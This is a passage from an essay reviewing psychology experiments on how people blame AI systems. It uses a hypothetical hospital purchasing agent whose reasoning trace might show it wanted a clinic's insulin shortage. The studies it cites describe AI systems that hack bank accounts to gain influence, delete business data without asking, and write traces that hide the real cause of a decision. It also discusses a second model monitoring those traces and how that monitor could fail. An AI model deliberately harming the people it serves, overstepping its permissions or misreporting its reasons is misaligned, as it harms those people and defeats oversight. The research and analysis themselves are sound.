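The group can shorten the task. In their 2022 paper, Baum and colleagues suggest giving the most relevant reasons first and the rest on request, because too much information can be counterproductive. The approval screen could show the date of the first delivery next to the date the clinic's stock will run out. Ordinary software could compare the two dates and block the order if the delivery would come too late, without anyone reading the trace.

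To catch warnings that nobody anticipated, the group could have a second language model read every trace. If it catches 18 of the 20 serious warnings and wrongly flags 1% of the other traces, staff would have about 118 traces to read in a year, which would take 94 hours instead of 8,000. Priya would not be to blame for the two missed warnings, but the group would owe the clinics affected an explanation of why it accepted that miss rate. The second model might also miss more warnings than the group expects if it adopts the agent's point of view, as METR's tended to.

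About 100 of the 118 flags would be false alarms, so staff might start dismissing them without much thought. Lotz and Wenzel note that people tend to confirm automated decisions rather than question them. The group could check by occasionally adding a trace with a known warning and counting how often staff notice it. If most trained staff miss these warnings, singling out Priya for missing a real one would be unfair.

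## How do people assign blame to machines, and does seeing the reasoning matter?

A nurse whose clinic has run out of insulin can blame someone without having a theory of responsibility. Psychologists study how people assign blame to machines, usually by having them read a short story in which a machine causes harm and then rate how much blame each party deserves. The ratings describe how people assign blame rather than how they should, so a philosopher who thinks it absurd to blame a robot can still accept all of them.

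### The path model of blame

Much of this research draws on a model by Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012). In this model, people who notice that something bad has happened first look for an agent that caused it, then decide whether the agent acted intentionally. If they think the act was intentional, they consider the agent's reasons, and blame it very little if those reasons justified the act. If they think it was unintentional, they consider whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether it could have. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) made this "path model of blame" the centre of a wider theory.

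A reasoning trace could affect some of these steps much more than others.

| What people consider | What the purchasing agent's trace could add |
| --- | --- |
| Did it cause the shortage? | Little, because the order record already shows this |
| Did it do so intentionally? | Whether it wrote that it wanted the shortage |
| If so, did its reasons justify this? | The reasons it wrote down |
| If not, should it have prevented the shortage? | Little, because this depends on its role and instructions |
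| If not, could it have prevented the shortage? | Whether it noticed the danger and considered an alternative |

If the nurse couldn't see a reasoning trace, she would probably treat the shortage as an accident and think about what the agent should have checked. Reading "I want this clinic to close" in a trace would lead her to treat the shortage as intentional and think about the agent's reasons instead.

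People may work through the steps in both directions. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the 2014 theory, Spellman argues that blame may influence people's reasoning about causes and alternatives as well as depend on it. If so, a nurse who is already angry with the agent might read "some delivery risk is acceptable" as callous, while a buyer who likes the agent might read it as realistic.

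### A person, a company and a robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared how people judge different kinds of agent for the same act. Each of the 513 US participants read one version of a story in which Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In half of the versions, a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill. In the others, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

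Participants rated the act and the agent on scales from 1 to 7. The figures below are partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in ratings that a factor explains after removing variation due to other factors.

| What Stuart and Kneer varied | Effect on how wrong the act seemed | Effect on blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether Jarvis knew | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Whether Jarvis was a person, company or robot | 0.001 | 0.038 |
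| Whether people fell ill | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Participants' blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. This surprised Stuart and Kneer, who had predicted in an earlier version of the paper that people would blame the employee most, the company less and the robot least. But participants blamed the company about as much as the employee.

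Participants did blame the robot less than the other agents when people fell ill. More surprisingly, they blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want to find a human who can answer for the harm. The evidence for this "inverse outcome effect" is fairly thin, since the difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not quite significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). If the effect is real, machines that learn from criticism might receive less of it after doing more harm.

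Participants were also more willing to say that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water if he knew he would (0.132), though average ratings stayed below the midpoint of the scale. A trace showing only that the purchasing agent foresaw the shortage might therefore lead some readers to suspect that the agent wanted it.

### Do people mean that the machine really knew?

We often say that a satnav knows the way without supposing that it has a mind. To test whether participants were speaking this loosely, Stuart and Kneer had them rate four statements: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If people said the robot knew only as a figure of speech, they should have preferred the weaker wordings for the robot but not for the employee. They showed no significant preference of this kind (0.004,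 p = 0.390), and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people attribute genuine knowledge to robots.

This conclusion seems too strong. The researchers had told the relevant participants that "Jarvis knows this", so agreeing that Jarvis knew may show only that they had read the story. The wording also made little difference for any of the agents, including the employee, who really did know. If participants had taken the quotation marks to mean "not really", they should have rejected the statement with quotation marks when it was about him. They probably didn't read the marks that way, so the test couldn't show whether they were speaking loosely about the robot.

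There is even less evidence about "intended". The published paper reports ratings of what Jarvis wanted but not of whether he acted intentionally, although the earlier version lists a question about that. Other studies that Stuart and Kneer review have mixed results. De Graaf and Malle found that people explain a robot's behaviour by its beliefs and desires, as they do with humans, but attribute needs and wants to robots less often. When Banks asked people directly whether a particular robot had a mind, roughly 60% said no.

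### What the machine seems able to understand

People's blame also depends on what they think a machine can understand. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart gave 347 participants a similar fertiliser story about one of three robots. The simplest robot had concepts such as potato and dollar but not pollution or human health. The second also had the concepts of pollution and human health, could use language to interact with people, and could form and test hypotheses about what they were thinking. The third also had something like emotions, and had learned "distress", for example, by associating it with a low battery.

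The robot's abilities had a large effect on whether participants thought it knew about the risk (0.347) and a moderately large one on blame (0.131), but almost none on whether they thought using the fertiliser was wrong (0.003). Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two. The third robot's emotions made no significant difference, so these participants don't seem to have shared Véliz's view that moral agency requires feeling.

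Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a machine once it can understand human minds. But the second robot had also gained the concepts of pollution and health, so either change could explain the result. The story also described even the simplest robot as aware of a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater, though it had no concept of pollution. Participants may have resolved this contradiction by deciding that the robot didn't really know about the risk.

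Participants also judged the company's decision to put the robot in charge as more wrong when the robot was simple (0.071). The difference in blame for the company was in the same direction but very small, and fell just short of significance (0.017, p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart take this to mean that people shift blame from a company to its machine as the machine becomes more sophisticated. A simpler explanation is that a robot with no concept of pollution is a bad choice for handling fertiliser, and people blame the company more for choosing it.

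In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo investigated whether people blame an AI system more when it seems to have a mind. In the first of three studies, 180 participants read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo program labelling Black people as gorillas, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company.

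This was only a correlation, so Joo then tried to change how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. In a story about an AI that had put high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines, some participants read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked hiking and *Star Wars*. Among the study's 163 participants, such details raised blame for the AI by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants rated each party separately this time, and how much they blamed the others did not change significantly.

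In the third study, 101 participants read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a small child. Describing the AI as a guitar-playing character who could make intentional decisions raised the share of responsibility participants assigned to it by 0.35 standard deviations and lowered the company's share by 0.34. Joo used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Neither result would have been significant in an ordinary two-tailed test.

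The shares in the first and third studies had to total 100%, so assigning more responsibility to the AI meant assigning less to someone else. When participants could rate the parties independently, the company's blame did not fall. These studies give some evidence that seeming to have a mind increases the blame a machine receives, but weak evidence that it reduces anyone else's.

Having a dog is irrelevant to who should get a vaccine first. If details like this can increase blame, the style of a trace might too, regardless of its content. A purchasing agent that writes "Hmm, wait, I'm worried about this" may seem to have more of a mind than one that writes "Delivery risk: 30%".

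### Who chose the harmful means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies based on a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In the first, a user tells the system to make money, and it chooses to do so by hacking. Using scales from 0 to 100, the 50 participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the losses (80 against 42) and was better able to foresee them (68 against 38).

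The later studies had about 160 participants each. Carro and Lagnado varied whether the instruction was to hack the accounts or just to make money, and then swapped the roles so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. These are the average blame ratings:

| Roles | Instructor, if told to hack | Hacker, if told to hack | Instructor, if told to make money | Hacker, if told to make money |
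| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human instructs AI | 87 | 47 | 50 | 74 |
| AI instructs human | 57 | 87 | 26 | 94 |

Participants put more blame on whoever chose to hack if the instructor had asked only for money. When the instructor asked for hacking, they put more blame on the human, whether that human gave the instruction or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI that follows orders as having little freedom to refuse, whereas a human accomplice could have said no.

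In another version, the AI chose the goal as well as the means. It reasoned that money would increase its influence in society, and hacked the accounts to get it. The AI's average blame rating was 73, almost the same as when it was trying to carry out the user's request, although learning about this motive might have been expected to increase blame.

Two further changes affected ratings of the user more than ratings of the AI. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. The paper's results paragraph for this study repeats the one for the next study, so this finding needs checking against the published data. In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the tool somewhat more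 than the model (79 versus 70), and they blamed the user less than when the AI was a single system (28 versus 50).

Other experiments suggest that whom people blame depends on who seems to be in control. NC State University reports that participants usually blamed a robot for an error when researchers told them it was autonomous and a human was only monitoring it.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes two experiments with 780 participants in total. In the story, an AI system at a hospital wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. A nurse either had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants rated the nurse much less responsible in the last case, by more than 1.39 standard deviations. Their ratings of the hospital's IT staff and board also changed in that case, by more than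 0.73 standard deviations, though the abstract doesn't state in which direction. Their ratings of the AI stayed about the same.

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied whether the system reliably responded to morally relevant reasons and whether some human understood its abilities and limits. These conditions affected the ratings of the IT staff (0.021) and the board (0.034), but not those of the AI or the nurse. This is a little surprising, because many philosophers think that an agent's own responsibility depends on whether it can respond to reasons. But the researchers varied both conditions together, so we can't tell the effect of responsiveness alone.

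### Mock jurors and blame that the machine cannot bear

American tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, doesn't let a jury assign fault to an AI system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign the blame they would otherwise have given it. They had 199 participants act as jurors in two of four stories, one of which resembles the clinic's deleted folder. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it, then divided it again among only the other three.

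In the first round, 36% of the jurors whose answers passed the checks gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One gave it 65% of the fault because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first." Another gave it 35% in the same story, but noted that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

One juror, for example, initially gave the victim 10% of the blame, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. If the company had to answer for its AI, its share would rise to 55%. Without the AI, however, this juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. In 71 of the 97 cases in which jurors had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share went to the victim or the user. Many jurors may have scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 cases where Nguyen and colleagues could allow for this (27%), the victim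 or the user still got more than a proportional share. If the hospital group were on trial, the clinic might get extra blame for not keeping a reserve of insulin.

The experiment also tested part of the path model, though only for the people and companies, not the AI. Nguyen and colleagues asked the jurors whether each party had caused the harm, whether it meant to, and whether it had a duty and the ability to prevent it. Among parties that had caused harm unintentionally, those with more duty and ability to prevent it received at least as much fault as those with less in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers randomly shuffled the shares of fault. Parties with identical answers received similar shares in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% at random. The model therefore predicted quite well who would get more blame, but not how much.

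Jurors who saw more of a mind in AI systems were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the story. The correlations were 0.12 for abilities such as planning and 0.11 for feelings such as pain, and neither was clearly different from zero. This need not contradict Joo's results, because Joo measured or altered how people saw the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that jurors used in daily life.

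### Why the results differ

Some studies find that people blame machines more than humans, and others find the opposite. Both can be true of the same machine, depending on whether the human it is compared with had the same role. In Carro and Lagnado's story, the AI that chose to hack got more blame (74) than the user who had asked only for money (50), but less than a human who made the same choice (94).

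In trolley stories that Stuart and Kneer review, people tended to blame humans more for acting and machines more for failing to act. One explanation is that people expect machines to save the greater number.

Small differences in wording can also affect blame. Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, adapted 18 stories of human wrongdoing to feature machines and found that people blamed the machines less across six kinds of moral violation. But the human and machine versions did not always match. The human referee was "intentionally making bad calls" to help a favoured team, while the robot referee was described only as making bad calls. Since people blame intentional acts more, this difference alone could have made the robot seem less blameworthy.

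The scale used to measure blame also affects the results. A juror who has to divide up legal fault may assign none to a machine, but the same person might rate its moral blame 3 out of 7 if that rating didn't change how much blame anyone else received.

Reading a story about a machine is also different from losing something because of one. *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (University of Washington, 2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot, Robovie, wrongly told people they had failed a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65% said it was at least partly to blame. The experiment had no human referee for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would have been angrier with a person.

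### How much ordinary blame can settle

Even if everyone blamed the purchasing agent, it might not deserve blame. Stuart and Kneer accept that their participants' judgments don't settle whether machines can be proper targets of blame. They think these judgments are still worth studying, partly because widespread blame of machines could come to matter in law and morality even if it rests on a mistake.

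Most moral theories would support some of these patterns, such as blaming an agent more if it knew about the harm or chose the harmful means itself. Other patterns look like errors. The user in the hacking story did the same thing whether Carro and Lagnado described the AI as one system or two, so it is hard to see why the user should deserve only about half as much blame in the two-system version. If the hospital group's lawyers described the purchasing agent as a planner, a checker and an ordering tool, they might lead people to blame the manager less without changing anything the manager did.

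### Does seeing the reasoning change blame?

None of these experiments showed participants a reasoning trace written by a language model. The researchers mostly told participants what the machine knew or wanted, so participants had no reason to doubt this information. A real trace may leave out something that affected the model's decision, and readers have to judge how far to trust it.

Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, studied how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect how people explain what happens when they work with it. Stuart and Kneer cite a study by Shank and DeSanti in which people attributed more mental states and more blame to AI systems after reading about their algorithms. This fits Lima and colleagues' worry that explanations might draw blame towards machines. But a description of an algorithm explains how a system works in general, while a trace is about one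 decision.

One experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) comes closer to varying the reasoning that participants see. Participants read about Taylor, a junior software developer whose job application an AI system rejects. Some participants saw no explanation from the system. Others saw an explanation that Taylor lacked experience, and a third group saw one that she was rejected because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the hiring firm each deserved.

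This design can show whether people respond differently when a machine gives a reason. It is less suited to showing how they respond to a bad reason that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Participants in the third group learned that the decision was sexist, but those who saw no explanation had no particular reason to think so. If the third group blamed the system more, it could be because they saw its reasoning or because they were judging a worse decision. The explanation was also a stated justification rather than a record of how the system reached its decision.

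Researchers could separate these effects by giving everyone the same story about the insulin order and dividing them into eight groups:

- One group sees no trace.
- Four groups see a trace in which the agent never mentions the clinic, accepts a 30% risk of a shortage, accepts a certain shortage, or wants the shortage.
- One group sees a trace of similar length about filling in the order form.
- One group sees no trace, but the story says that the agent wanted the shortage.
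- One group sees the trace in which the agent wants the shortage, with a warning that traces can misdescribe why a system acted.

The traces should come from real runs of a model, with several of each kind, so that the results don't depend on one choice of words. If the trace about the order form increased blame, merely watching a machine reason would have made it seem more blameworthy. If stating the agent's wish in the story increased blame as much as showing a trace that expressed it, the information would matter and the machine's own words would add little.

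Participants should rate the agent, its developer, the hospital group and Priya, who approved the order, on separate scales. They should also predict what the agent would do if both suppliers charged the same price. Someone who says the agent wanted the shortage, and means it, should expect it to choose the unreliable supplier even then. Asking for this prediction would be a better test of whether people mean such words than putting quotation marks around them.

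The researchers would need about 130 people in each group, or 1,040 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, the size Joo reported for the AI's responsibility in the third study. That study had 101 people in two groups.

A further version could test whether traces make people's blame more accurate. Suppose the researchers reran the agent with and without the manager's email and found that the email caused the switch, although the trace mentioned only the price. They could show this trace to only some participants, then ask all of them why the agent switched and how sure they were. If participants who read the trace were more confident that the agent was only trying to save money, the trace would have made their judgment worse.
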